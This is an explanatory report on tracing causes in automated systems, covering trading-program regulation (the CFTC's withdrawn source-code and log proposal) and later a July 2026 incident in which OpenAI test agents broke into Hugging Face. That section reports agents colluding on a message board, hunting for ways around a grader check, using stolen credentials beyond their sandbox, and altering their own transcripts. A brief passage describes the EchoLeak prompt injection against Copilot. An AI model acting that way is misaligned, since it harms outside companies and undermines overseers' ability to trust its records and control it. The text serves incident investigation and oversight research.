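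Yang, Paddrik and colleagues used a simulated E-mini market in 2012, and Gao, Vytelingum and colleagues (2024) used an agent-based model of high-frequency trading to analyse flash crashes. Running such a model gives a definite answer to a but-for question, but the answer depends on the rules the modeller supplied.

Modellers try to make those rules realistic by fitting them to data. They run the simulation many times and compare its output with statistics from the real market, such as volatility, trading volume and how often large price changes occur. They then adjust settings, such as the number of trend followers or the market makers' limits, until the simulated statistics are close to the real ones. Most of the data come from ordinary days, when traders rarely reach a loss limit or switch off their systems, so the fit is weakest for the behaviour that matters most in a crash.

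A more basic difficulty is that different rules can produce the same prices. Suppose a fund sells 100 contracts and the price falls by 4 points. In one model, it takes sales of 50 contracts to lower the price by a point, and other programs sell 25 contracts for every point that the price falls. If F is the total fall:

F = (100 + 25F) / 50, so F = 4

In a second model, nobody reacts to the fall, but the order book is thinner, so 25 contracts are enough to lower the price by a point. The fund's sale of 100 contracts again lowers the price by 4 points. In both models, a sale of S contracts lowers the price by S/25 points, so no amount of price data of this kind would distinguish them. Yet if a regulator banned the reacting programs, the fall would shrink to 2 points in the first model and stay at 4 in the second.

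An order record could distinguish these two models, because the other programs sell 100 contracts in one and none in the other. It would not by itself show whether those programs sold because the price had fallen or because they were already scheduled to sell then. To find out, the investigator would need data from days when the same programs were running but the fund sold different amounts, or nothing. There may be thousands of such days for ordinary trading, but not for a crash.

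Sometimes the modeller already knows the trading rule. Before the crash of October 1987, many institutions used portfolio insurance, which meant selling futures as prices fell to limit losses. Kyle and Obizhaeva recall that Hayne Leland, an academic closely associated with the strategy, told Congress in July 1987 that a fall of about 4 per cent could lead to $4 billion of sales. Their formula implies that those sales would have lowered prices by almost another 4 per cent, unless other investors stepped in to buy.

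That second fall would require more sales, and so on. If each round of selling produces a fall r times as large as the previous one, an initial fall of 4 per cent grows to a total of about 4%/(1 − r). The total is 8 per cent if r is 0.5 and 40 per cent if r is 0.9. A modeller who knew exactly how portfolio insurers behaved could still be badly wrong about the size of the crash, because r also depends on how many other investors would buy as prices fell.

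Simulations are more useful for testing whether an explanation is possible. If a large sale can produce a crash of the right size only when the simulated market makers behave in ways that no real firm does, the explanation is probably wrong. A regulator can also test a trading pause in several models that fit the data about equally well. If the pause helps in all of them, the regulator has a good case for it even without knowing which model is right.

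The square-root law is another check on a simulation, as long as the modeller did not tune the simulation to produce it. If impact in the simulated market grows in proportion to order size, the simulation is probably wrong about how traders respond to one another. Reproducing the law is weaker evidence that the simulation is right, because both market makers who fear informed traders and a purely mechanical order book can produce it. An investigator who had the firm's actual program could rerun it, much as an operator might rerun an AI agent from a saved state, but would still have to model the other traders.

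## The US proposal to preserve trading source code and log files

An investigator can rerun a trading program only if the firm still has the version and settings that were in use at the time. From 2015 to 2020 the CFTC considered requiring the most active automated traders in US futures to keep both. The requirement was part of a set of proposals that also covered risk controls and the registration of trading firms. The original proposal, the CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading*, reports that automated systems took part in over 60 per cent of futures volume in roughly the two years to October 2014.

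### From repository to special call

The first version, published in December 2015, would have required each firm to maintain a "source code repository" with copies of all the code it used in live trading. The firm would also have had to record who made each material change, when, and for what coding purpose. CFTC staff could have inspected the repository under the ordinary rule for business records, without a subpoena.

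Some traders took the word "repository" to mean that they would have to deposit their code with the government. In its revised proposal, the CFTC (2016) said it had never intended this and did not want routine access. It also removed source code from the ordinary rule for business records, so staff would need either a subpoena or a "special call" to obtain it. A special call is a demand for information that the CFTC's surveillance staff normally issue on their own authority, but the commissioners would have to approve each one for source code. The revision applied to firms that traded at least 20,000 contracts a day on average. The CFTC estimated that there were about 120 such firms, down from 420 covered by the first version.

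The revision also removed two requirements that might have produced evidence of purpose. Firms would no longer have to record the coding purpose of each change, or document the strategy and design of their own trading software. People do sometimes put their intentions in writing. The specification for Navinder Sarao's software, for example, included the words "he doesn't want to be hit". But a firm that planned to spoof might have written something misleading.

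### Three kinds of record

Under the 2016 text, firms would have kept three kinds of record for five years:

- Source code, which the CFTC defined broadly to include scripts, formulas, logic built into chips, configuration files and the parameters fed into a trading system.
- Records of material changes to the source code, including who made each change and when, if the firm recorded that.
- Log files of the trading system's activity, including a chronological record of its actions.

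Including parameters matters because the same code can behave very differently under different settings. Suppose a program has a setting for how long a large order stays in the market after a small order on the other side fills. With the setting at 300 milliseconds, the program acts like the spoofer's program in the earlier example, but with it at an hour, the large order has a real chance of trading.

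The CFTC added log files to the proposal after a public roundtable in June 2016. Several participants and commenters had told it that source code alone would not identify the cause of a trading problem. Code sets out what a program will do under many conditions, but not which of those conditions arose. A log might show whether the trigger was market data, a changed parameter or a particular component of the code.

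The proposal would have required firms to keep the logs they already made but not to create new ones, and it did not specify what a log should contain. The CFTC expected logs to be at least about as detailed as the audit trails that exchanges already required from firms with direct access. But a firm whose log listed only its own orders would have complied, and an investigator would have learned little from it that the exchange did not already know. A firm could also have responded by logging less, although this would have made its own programs harder to repair.

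In its cost estimate, the CFTC assumed somewhat more than the rule required. It said firms would need a version control system, which stores each change to the code, and a log management system. It put the initial cost at $41,840 for a firm that had neither, a small sum for a firm trading 20,000 contracts a day.

### The argument over access

Better Markets, a non-profit that campaigns for financial reform, called the source code provisions the most important part of the proposal. It argued that without them, regulators faced the "impossible task of reconstructing manipulative algorithms from market data alone". "Impossible" is too strong for rules as simple as the one in Sarao's software, but order data are much less informative about a rule that depends on a forecast or on prices in another market, or that covers conditions that have not yet occurred.

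Critics mostly objected to the CFTC's access to the code. Trading firms regard their code as a trade secret and feared that hackers or departing officials would take it. The CFTC's commissioners approved the revision two to one, with J. Christopher Giancarlo dissenting. Giancarlo (2016), in *Statement of Dissent by Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo Regarding Supplemental Notice*, pointed out that hackers had recently stolen 21.5 million personnel records from another federal agency. He wanted the CFTC to promise, for example, that it would read code only at the firm's premises or on computers not connected to the internet. The CFTC had mentioned both precautions as possibilities but had not put them in the rule. The security objection was reasonable, but the CFTC could have met much of it by including them.

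Other critics doubted that the CFTC could make sense of the code. FIA (2016), the futures industry's trade association, quoted Michael Conaway, the chairman of the House Agriculture Committee, as saying, "I don't know what they would do with it." *Opening Statement of Commissioner J. Christopher Giancarlo before the CFTC Staff Roundtable* (2016) makes a similar point about reading millions of lines of code during a market crisis. That is a good argument against relying on source code to stop a crash in progress, but a much weaker one against using it in an investigation that lasts months or years, like the SEC's into Knight Capital, which traced the fault to a change that programmers had made seven years earlier.

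Giancarlo also rejected the CFTC's comparison between source code and ordinary trading records, because code contains instructions for a firm's future strategy. He was right about code still in use. But the version a firm ran on the day of a crash is also a record of how it traded that day, and the firm may have since replaced that version.

The critics mainly argued that the CFTC could already get source code with a subpoena. FIA wrote that this required court approval, but Giancarlo explained that the commissioners could issue a subpoena by a vote, and that the recipient could then ask a court to review it. A special call would also have needed a vote, so it would not have been any faster. It would mainly have removed the firm's chance to contest the demand. Giancarlo added that the rule did not stop surveillance staff from passing the code to enforcement staff, who would otherwise need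 a subpoena.

The CFTC replied that subpoenas were mainly for investigating possible violations of the law. Its surveillance staff might need to study a market disruption when nobody was suspected of wrongdoing, as in the first months after the crash of May 2010. This need is legitimate, but it does not explain why firms should lose the right to object.

However, a subpoena can only obtain records that a firm has kept. The CFTC did not charge Sarao until almost five years after the crash. A trading firm that changed its software every week could have used more than 250 versions in that time. Even the proposed five-year retention period would only just have covered the day of the crash.

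Many opponents of giving the CFTC easy access to source code accepted a requirement to preserve it. The Managed Funds Association, which represents hedge funds and similar firms, objected to a "repository" but supported a rule requiring firms to preserve source code and track changes to it. In Markets Media's *The CFTC (Still) Wants Your Intellectual Property*, the law firm Crow & Cushing similarly suggested that firms keep every version of their code and that the CFTC obtain it by subpoena. This compromise would have preserved most of the evidence without giving the CFTC new powers to demand it.

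The proposal would not have settled how to handle software that firms bought from vendors. The 2016 text made the trading firm responsible for producing the vendor's code, even if the firm had never seen it. Vendors said at the roundtable that they did not give customers their source code. Requiring vendors to preserve their own code would have been more practical, but the CFTC would have needed the authority to do so.

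### Withdrawal in 2020

The CFTC never adopted either version. On 25 June 2020, it voted three to two to withdraw the whole of Regulation Automated Trading, according to Morgan Lewis' *Farewell Reg AT, Hello Electronic Trading Principles* (2020). The CFTC's *Regulation Automated Trading; Withdrawal* (2020) specifically rejects registration of more trading firms, access to source code without a subpoena, and detailed rules about risk controls. It does not give a separate reason for dropping the duty to preserve code and logs.

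Commissioner Brian Quintenz, who voted for withdrawal, said access without a subpoena was probably unconstitutional. Rostin Behnam, who voted against it, argued that opposition to a few of the original ideas did not justify discarding the rest. His argument applies particularly well to preservation, which several critics had been willing to accept.

The CFTC instead adopted three principles for futures exchanges. Under *Electronic Trading Risk Principles* (2021), an exchange must have rules to prevent, detect and reduce disruptions from electronic trading, apply risk controls to all electronic orders before they trade, and promptly report significant disruptions to the CFTC. The principles do not require trading firms to keep the code or logs that would explain a disruption. In March 2021 the CFTC's *Regulatory Flexibility Agenda* (2021) listed Regulation Automated Trading as withdrawn and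 superseded by the new principles.

### What the three records would have added

The table shows what the three kinds of record could add in a case like the earlier example, where a market maker and a spoofer sent identical messages:

| Record | Decision logic | Algorithm state | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Source code and settings | The rule for cancelling, including conditions that did not arise | Only the settings | Indirect evidence, from what the rule is good for |
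| Change history | Earlier versions of the rule | Which settings applied on the day, if the firm tracked them | Possibly a programmer's note |
| Log files | Which part of the rule triggered the cancellation, if logged | Whatever the firm chose to log, such as a forecast or a timer | Little on their own |

The spoofer's code, unlike the market maker's, would contain the timer and the rule to cancel if buyers came close. A good log would show the market maker's estimate of the share's value rising just before the cancellation. These records would show which rule produced the orders, which the audit trail could not do.

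These records would be less conclusive about purpose. Suppose the change history shows that a programmer added the rule about approaching buyers the day after someone bought all the shares in one of the large offers. A spoofer would want that rule because he never meant to sell, but an honest trader who had just lost money to a better-informed buyer might want it too. To tell which, an investigator would probably need the messages requesting the change, and the three kinds of record did not include messages.

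If the log omits part of the algorithm's state, an investigator may be able to recover it by rerunning the code on the day's market data. This works only if the data reach the program in the same sequence as before. When a futures price change and a fill arrive within microseconds of each other, reversing them could make the program send different orders. The exchange's timestamps do not show which reached the firm first, so a log of incoming messages would help more with the rerun than a longer log of outgoing orders.

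One firm's records do not show how other traders reacted. After a crash, the CFTC could have asked all 120 or so firms for their records and tried to run their programs together, but this would still have left out smaller futures traders, programs that traded only shares, and human decisions.

### Strategies held in learned weights

The CFTC wrote its definition with conventional programs in mind. It described source code as commands in a language "readable by natural persons", but also included parameters. In a neural network, the strategy is mostly in the weights, which are numbers adjusted during training that determine how the network turns market data into orders. The text does not clearly settle whether parameters include weights or only settings that somebody enters.

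Even with the weights, an investigator might find no line of code that sets when to cancel a large order, because the rule would be spread across thousands or millions of numbers. The investigator could still run the network on recorded data and change one input at a time, for instance removing the small order to see whether the program still places the large one. Such tests can show what the program does under the chosen conditions, but they can miss behaviour that appears only under other conditions.

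The training code might be more informative, because it contains the reward that the program learned to maximise. But if that reward was only profit, it would reveal little about the method the program learned. The 2016 definition does not mention training code or training data.

If a program continues to learn while it trades, its weights at 10:15 may differ from those at 10:00. A history of programmers' edits would not include these changes. The firm would have to save copies of the weights throughout the day, or keep enough data to repeat the learning exactly.

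### European algorithm identifiers

Since January 2018, the European Union's MiFID II rules have required a much smaller piece of information. When an investment firm reports a trade, it must identify the person or algorithm that made the investment decision and the person or algorithm responsible for the execution, such as the choice of exchange. The firm must assign each algorithm an identifier unique to that set of code or trading strategy. The SEC declined to require something close to this in 2012.

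The identifiers can help an investigator separate programs that trade through the same account. Suppose a small purchase and a large offer to sell repeatedly appear together. The pattern may be an accident if two unrelated algorithms sent the orders, but they were probably coordinated if one algorithm sent both. An honest market maker's program would also coordinate orders this way.

An identifier shows which program acted, but not what it computed. The market maker's program would carry the same identifier whether it cancelled an offer because its estimate had risen or because its holding had reached the target. The identifier can also be wrong if the firm is mistaken about which code its systems are running. Knight believed it had installed new code on all its servers, so it would probably have given the same identifier to orders from the one server still running the old code.

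## The Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026: what AI agents' own records showed

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Investigators could read the messages the agents sent one another and the reasoning the agents wrote down before acting, which even the CFTC's abandoned proposal would not have covered. These records were enough to identify the agents and reconstruct most of what they did, but two reports published on the same day still gave different motives for the intrusion.

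The test, called ExploitGym, measures whether a model can use a given software flaw to break into a target program. From 7 July OpenAI ran it on tens of thousands of agents, each meant to work alone in a sealed-off computing environment. OpenAI had switched off some of the safeguards in its products so the test would measure the models' full ability. An unreleased research model powered about 95 per cent of the agents in the attack, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a model OpenAI sells, powered the rest.

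### What Hugging Face could see

Hugging Face announced the intrusion on 16 July. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) attributed the intrusion to "an autonomous AI agent system" and reported unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several credentials. The company had reconstructed more than 17,000 events but did not know which model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say* reports that Hugging Face had also gone to the police without knowing whom to accuse.

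Hugging Face's own logs were good evidence of what the intruder had reached, but much worse evidence of identity than the CAT would be, because the agents had used other people's credentials.

Hugging Face later published a longer timeline of about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July, which Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) quotes. Hugging Face recovered the actions from logs that the intruder had left on an outside computing service and matched them with its own logs, so its account depended partly on the intruder's records. The timeline refers to a single "agent", but OpenAI's records later showed that about 700 agents had taken part.

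### How the two companies matched their records

OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on 17 July, but only as a customer worried about its own data. Two days later a monitoring tool alerted OpenAI to unusual activity on its research network, with no apparent link to Hugging Face. On 20 July its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored with another company, and they warned Hugging Face. According to OpenAI's technical report of August 2026, Hugging Face had already replaced two of those credentials after the attack, and its own investigation had found both the storage account and the name of an OpenAI server. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, calls this his favourite detail, because OpenAI learned of its role by asking for a fix that Hugging Face had already made.

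The CAT is designed to link order numbers across firms. In this intrusion, the link depended on one company finding the right files and contacting the other.

OpenAI could have understood its own records sooner. On 27 June an alert led its staff to an ExploitGym run in which agents were exchanging messages through a shared server, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such missed warnings. Similarly, Knight Capital's staff received 97 emails about the faulty routine before the market opened.

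### What the investigators could read

OpenAI invited two employees of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. The three spent six days at OpenAI and wrote a report, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), which both organisations published. They counted about 1,200 agents that exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board. About 700 of those agents joined the attack.

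Besides the messages, the investigators had about 1,300 transcripts, each recording one agent's run. A transcript contains the agent's tool calls (its instructions to other software), their results, and its chain of thought, which is the text a language model writes to work through a problem before it answers or acts.

| | Order-level audit trail | Records of the agents |
|---|---|---|
| Actions | Orders, changes, cancellations and trades | Tool calls and their results |
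| Timing | To the millisecond or finer | Start and end of each run, with the times between them estimated later |
| Communication | None, apart from the orders themselves | Messages, with the writer and often the readers |
| Reasons | None | Chain of thought |
| Who keeps the record | Exchanges and brokers | The agents' operator |

The agents' records gave less accurate times than an exchange's. Wijk and colleagues estimated when each action took place from moments when an agent happened to check the time. In tests on known times, the typical error was 12 seconds, but the worst was about nine hours. The estimates are good enough to follow an attack lasting days, but they can leave it unclear which of two nearly simultaneous discoveries came first.

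The records of which agent read which message have no equivalent in a market. An investigator of the 2010 crash could see that a program sold after a large order arrived, but not whether the program had reacted to that order. Wijk and colleagues could often find the message an agent had read and the reasoning that followed. They had an AI model rate, from 1 to 5, how much each message changed what its reader did. The ratings help identify influential messages, but they are a model's judgement after the event and do not show what the reader would have done without the message.

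The completeness of the records mattered a great deal. OpenAI first supplied about 285 transcripts, chosen by searching for signs of the intrusion. Tests suggested that these covered only about 30 per cent of the messages about the attack. After OpenAI provided a broader set, the investigators traced 93 of 100 randomly chosen messages to the exact actions that produced them, and six more to a likely source.

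Nobody could read all the transcripts in six days, since many ran to millions of tokens (words or parts of words). The investigators gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found that it made errors and often adopted the viewpoint of the agents it was reading about, and they could not rule out that it had misled them.

The agents had also altered the recorded contents of tool calls in at least 96 of the transcripts, or about 7 per cent. All the alterations the investigators found were small, obvious tests. OpenAI, however, states that no tampering it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. The two claims are hard to reconcile, because Wijk and colleagues found the alterations in transcripts that OpenAI had given them. The graders and the investigators may have used different logs, but neither report explains the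 discrepancy.

### The disagreement about motive

Fortune (2026) reported in July that the agents had been looking for test answers in Hugging Face's datasets, and OpenAI in August still described the intrusion as an attempt to find or steal solutions. Wijk and colleagues concluded instead that the attack "seemed primarily motivated by understanding the implementation of the scorer", the program that decides whether an agent has passed.

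Their best argument is that the agents already had the answers. To pass, an agent had to submit a "flag", a piece of data meant to prove that it had broken into its target. Within hours of the message board's creation, agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper that introduced ExploitGym and expected the scorer to check their transcripts and reject a flag obtained in the wrong way. From the evening of 9 July until the attack began, most of the activity on the board concerned ways around this check. Many agents had also concluded that their task was impossible, which would mean there was no proper solution to steal.

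The agents wrongly expected a check that OpenAI had not set up, and they could have passed by submitting the flag. Somebody who knew the real scoring rule but saw only the agents' actions would have struggled to explain why they broke into another company when they already had what they needed. Their false expectation was visible only in their messages and reasoning. An analyst who inferred their objective from their actions, assuming they acted nearly optimally, would probably have got it wrong.

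The investigators also had GPT-5.6 Sol classify the reasons of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour. An agent could have several:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| A solution, or records of other agents' runs | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
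| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the difference between 97 and 89 is small and the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail. When the model had to assign each agent one main reason, it assigned the scorer to about 60 per cent and solutions or other agents' runs to about 30 per cent. The second category is ambiguous, because a record of an earlier run might contain a solution or might show how the scorer had treated that run.

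The agents that started the attack may also have had different reasons from those that joined later. The agent that first requested Hugging Face credentials wanted a restricted dataset of earlier runs on a similar test. The agent that first ran its own commands on Hugging Face's servers wrote that it might retrieve "prior agents' hidden logs for exact task". Both reasons fit OpenAI's explanation at least as well as the investigators'. Wijk and colleagues are probably right about most of the agents that joined, but no single motive explains why all 700 agents took part.

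The agents' behaviour here supports their written reasoning, though such reasoning can be an unreliable guide to what drives a model. Some agents ran experiments that were useful only for learning how the scorer worked, and the results could arrive only after their own runs had ended.

Those experiments also bear on a simpler explanation. One of the investigators wrote a personal essay for Planned Obsolescence, and a reader of a reposted copy suggested that the agents were just trying very hard to complete their tasks. That explains the cheating, but an agent gains nothing on its own task by helping others after it has finished. Many of the volunteers, however, had little to lose by helping, because they had concluded that they would fail anyway. OpenAI thinks the habit of cooperating came from training in which agents did better by working together.

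The investigation was not fully independent. OpenAI chose the dates it covered, removed some details as trade secrets and limited direct quotations from the agents' reasoning to 30. Wijk and colleagues admit that fear of discouraging other companies from inviting investigators affected some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions. They report that no redaction removed anything important to those conclusions, except where they note it.

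### Which agent caused the attack

The messages make it fairly easy to trace who did what. The agents chose their own names:

| Approximate time (UTC) | Agent | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| 8 July, 23:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Sets up the main message board |
| 9 July, after 08:00 | PHASEONE10841 | Asks the others for Hugging Face credentials |
| 10 July, 09:40 | 38148c | Finds working credentials and posts them |
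| 11 July, 04:40 | 38148c | Obtains internal data from a Hugging Face server |
| 11 July, 16:00 | JAN183411 | Runs its own commands on the servers, then coordinates others |

After 38148c's second discovery, another agent repeated it and posted the method. The share of agents on the board taking part in the attack then rose quickly from about 20 per cent to over 90 per cent. Direct orders don't explain most of this rise, since only 25 of the 100 agents in the sample cited an assignment. The agents had the same problem, and the posted method was a possible solution.

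PHASEONE10841 started both the board and the search for credentials, but the attack might well have happened without it. Other agents had set up a smaller board several hours earlier. After OpenAI wiped an older board on 6 July, agents were communicating again within a day of the first new runs. Removing PHASEONE10841 would probably have delayed the cooperation or made it smaller.

Agent 38148c is a stronger candidate for a but-for cause, because it made two of the discoveries the attack depended on. The credentials were probably replaceable, since agents in an unrelated training run had found six exposed Hugging Face credentials in May. It is harder to know how soon another agent would have found a way into the servers. Even a delay could have mattered, because many of the agents stopped running about 21 hours after 38148c's second discovery.

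Suppose 300 agents are looking for a way in and each has an independent 1 per cent chance of finding one that day. Without the agent that succeeded, the chance that at least one of the other 299 would have succeeded is 1 − 0.99²⁹⁹, or about 95 per cent. The real agents were not independent, because nearly all ran on the same model and read the same messages. If one copy can find a method, other copies probably can too, but they may also all miss it for the same reason.

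The attack continued after its leaders were gone. At about 01:30 on 12 July, a large share of the agents stopped at once for unknown reasons, and by then all 11 agents that GPT-5.6 Sol had classified as the main coordinators were gone. Activity fell sharply, but other agents kept attacking until Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July. It is unclear how much the leaders had contributed, because many ordinary agents stopped at the same time and the attack had produced little of use about the scorer.

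The conditions that all the agents shared are more convincing but-for causes than any one agent. OpenAI found that 198 of the 898 tasks (22 per cent) had never been solved by any model, yet these made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. Agents with solvable tasks had much less reason to look for help. Agents could find one another through the shared server. OpenAI also found that probing of off-limits systems had become more common during one of the training runs behind the research model, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. METR wants outside investigators to examine such links to training, according to The Decoder, but OpenAI's agreement with Wijk and colleagues excluded those links.

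OpenAI could test some of these conditions by experiment, which nobody could do with the market of May 2010. It found that agents' tendency to attack infrastructure during ExploitGym could fall more than a hundredfold when they ran with the instructions and software of its commercial products. This is good evidence that the test conditions mattered, but it does not show what would have happened between 8 and 13 July without 38148c. Neither report describes a rerun with one agent missing, and Wijk and colleagues could not have attempted one because OpenAI had locked away the research model.

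### How far the comparison with trading programs goes

Like trading programs, the agents reacted to one another, so an agent's share of the activity is a poor measure of its effect. PHASEONE[big], a successor to PHASEONE10841, sent about 10 per cent of all assignments on the board while it was active but was not a main coordinator of the attack. CME's figures for the large seller's share of trading in 2010 had the same weakness.

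Trading programs, however, mostly influence one another through prices and orders, while the agents explained their plans in words. Competing firms also write their programs separately, so removing one firm's program from a market removes its trading rule unless another firm uses a similar one. Removing one agent left hundreds of copies of the same model. The agents also altered parts of their own transcripts, and a trading program cannot normally rewrite an exchange's record of its orders.

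The records also separate the agents' purposes from those of the people who ran them. In the spoofing trials, prosecutors used a program's design as evidence of what its owner wanted. Many of the agents wrote that attacking Hugging Face was outside their task, and one justified continuing with "task impossible, peers doing it". This is evidence that the agents considered the limits OpenAI had set, not that anybody at OpenAI wanted them to break in. On the day OpenAI disclosed its role, Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, said he strongly believed that OpenAI had no malicious intent, according to The Record. A negligence claim against OpenAI would depend more on what its staff knew after the 27 June alert, and why they let the run continue, than on the agents' reasoning.

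## What logs of AI agents would need to record

Investigators could study why agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 because OpenAI had kept the agents' written reasoning. If an operator keeps only a list of its agents' actions, an investigator has little more than an order-level audit trail. The four questions about a suspicious trade also apply to an agent that deletes a customer's database or pays the wrong supplier, and answering each question requires different records.

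### Records for the four questions

| Question | Records needed | What may stay unknown |
|---|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Every tool call with its arguments, result and time | Effects that the tool did not report |
| Which program acted, and in what state? | Exact model version, instructions, context, stored memory, available tools, sampling settings | How the model's weights turn that state into actions |
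| Why did it act? | Written reasoning, requests from users, the operator's instructions and messages | Influences that the reasoning omits |
| What effect did it have? | Messages to and from other agents, saved states for reruns | How people and outside systems would otherwise have reacted |

The context is all the text the model can use at a given moment. The sampling settings control how much chance affects its choice of words.

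A log can include every action and still be of little use. *Auditable Agents* (2026) gives the example of a log that records an agent's call to a database but not the query or the data that came back. An order record without prices or sizes would have the same defect. Better logs give each call and its result a shared identifier, as do those of OpenClaw, the agent studied in *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026). If a call appears in OpenClaw's general log but not in the session transcript, somebody may have altered the transcript.

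An agent's state is easier to save than a market's. A language model's weights normally stay fixed while it works, so the part of the agent's state that changes is mostly text, including tool results, earlier reasoning and any stored notes. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (2026) recommends collecting as much of this text as possible over the whole run, along with the origin of any outside data.

The origin of an instruction matters because an agent may follow instructions it finds in a web page or an email. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) discusses EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that meant a malicious email with hidden instructions could make Copilot reveal private information, even if the user did nothing. Public advisories explain what happened but not why Copilot complied. To find out, an investigator would need the email, the intermediate prompts,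 the model's reasoning and the history of changes to Copilot's defences.

The model's name alone does not identify the program. Ezell and colleagues recall that an OpenAI update in April 2025 made GPT-4o excessively flattering, although the model's name stayed the same. OpenAI suspected that several changes that had each looked beneficial had combined to cause the problem.

### Rerunning an agent from a saved state

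With a saved state, an investigator can change one thing and rerun the agent many times. Suppose an agent deleted a customer database soon after reading an email. The investigator restores the agent to the moment before it read the email, then runs it 100 times with the email and 100 times without it. The agent deletes the database in 90 of the runs with the email and 15 of the runs without it. The email raises the probability of deletion by about 75 percentage points, give or take 9 for sampling error.

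These figures also put bounds on the probability that the email was a but-for cause of the one actual deletion. Out of 100 equally likely ways that chance could play out, the agent deletes the database in 90 if it reads the email and in 15 if it does not. If all 15 are among the 90, the other 75 deletions depend on the email. At least 5 of the 15 must be among the 90, because only 10 cases fall outside them, so at most 85 deletions depend on the email. Leaving sampling error aside, the probability is therefore between 75/90 and 85/90, or 83 and 94 per cent. Unlike an average price impact, these bounds apply to the single event, because every run starts from the state the agent was actually in.

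Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, used reruns to measure the influence of single sentences in a model's reasoning. They chose ten difficult mathematics problems that a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model solved between 25 and 75 per cent of the time, and took one correct and one incorrect solution to each. For every sentence, they ran the model 100 times with the sentence in place and 100 times with the model writing a new sentence there instead. They kept only the replacements that differed enough in meaning, then compared the final answers:

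importance = Σ P(a) × log[P(a)/Q(a)]

P(a) is the probability of answer a without the sentence, Q(a) is its probability with the sentence, and the sum runs over all answers. If the sentence does not change these probabilities, its importance is zero. If it raises the probability of one of two answers from 50 to 90 per cent, its importance is about 0.51, using natural logarithms.

Sentences that set out a plan or reconsidered an earlier step had the most influence. Calculations had less, although they had seemed the most important in a simpler test in which Bogdan and colleagues stopped the model after each sentence and made it answer. This is probably because once the model has chosen a plan, it will usually do the calculation anyway, so removing one version of it changes little. Twenty solutions from one fairly small model are limited evidence about agents that work for days. But an investigator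 should expect the same pattern in an agent's log, where a much earlier decision may have made the step just before a harmful action almost inevitable.

Removing a sentence once can also understate its influence, because the model may write the same idea again later. *Thought Branches* (2025) addresses this by measuring the effect of keeping the idea out of the reasoning altogether.

Reading the log is a poor substitute for these experiments. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (Du, Hoyle and colleagues, 2026) compares two similar sentences from a model's solution to a geometry problem, both of which express doubt about whether the model had made an error. The first did not change the probability of the model's eventual answer, but the second raised it from about 52 to 94 per cent. The researchers also asked other language models to pick out the influential steps from the text alone. The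 more capable models did better than a simple baseline but still fell well short of what the data allowed.

#### The outside world does not replay

An investigator who reruns an agent can supply the recorded tool results as long as the agent repeats its original actions. If the agent opens a different file or sends a different message, the log contains no result for that action. A saved copy of the files would provide the contents of the different file, but the investigator cannot restore another company's servers to their earlier state or determine how people would have answered a different email.

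The same difficulty arises on a smaller scale when several agents exchange messages. An investigator can rerun them together if the operator saved all their states at the same point. If the operator saved only one agent's state, the investigator has to replay the other agents' old messages, even when those messages no longer fit what the rerun agent has written.

#### Identical inputs, different outputs

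Even an exact copy of the agent's state may not reproduce its behaviour. A language model writes one token at a time by calculating a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls how often it picks a less probable token. In practice, the same input often produces different text even at a temperature of zero, when the model always picks the most probable token and its output should not vary.

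Thinking Machines Lab's *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published in September 2025, traces the problem to how servers batch requests. A server processes many users' requests together, and the size of the batch affects the sequence in which it adds numbers. The sequence matters because computers round after each step. With three digits of precision, 100 + 0.4 rounds to 100, and adding another 0.4 still gives 100. But adding 0.4 + 0.4 first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101. When two tokens are almost equally probable, a tiny rounding difference can change which one the model picks, and everything it writes afterwards may differ.

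*Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) reports that when the lab ran one prompt 1,000 times at a temperature of zero, it got 80 different texts, which first diverged at the 103rd token. After the lab rewrote the arithmetic routines so that batch size no longer affected their results, all 1,000 runs gave the same text. The fix slows the model down. A forum thread with the same title as the lab's post, *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, describes a test in which a task took 42 seconds with the fix and 26 without it.

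Exact replay also fails if the operator changes the processors or the software that runs the model. Ezell and colleagues recommend recording the model version, random seed and temperature. Exact replay requires all three, but the log would also need to identify the hardware and software, and the operator would have to keep both available.

An investigator can estimate an email's influence without reproducing the original run word for word, as long as the reruns reflect how the agent tends to behave in that state. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) proposes reporting how often an unchanged rerun takes the same action as the original, so that readers can judge how faithful the replay is. If unchanged reruns often differ from one another, the investigator needs more reruns to detect a small effect.

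### Whether written reasoning shows the real grounds

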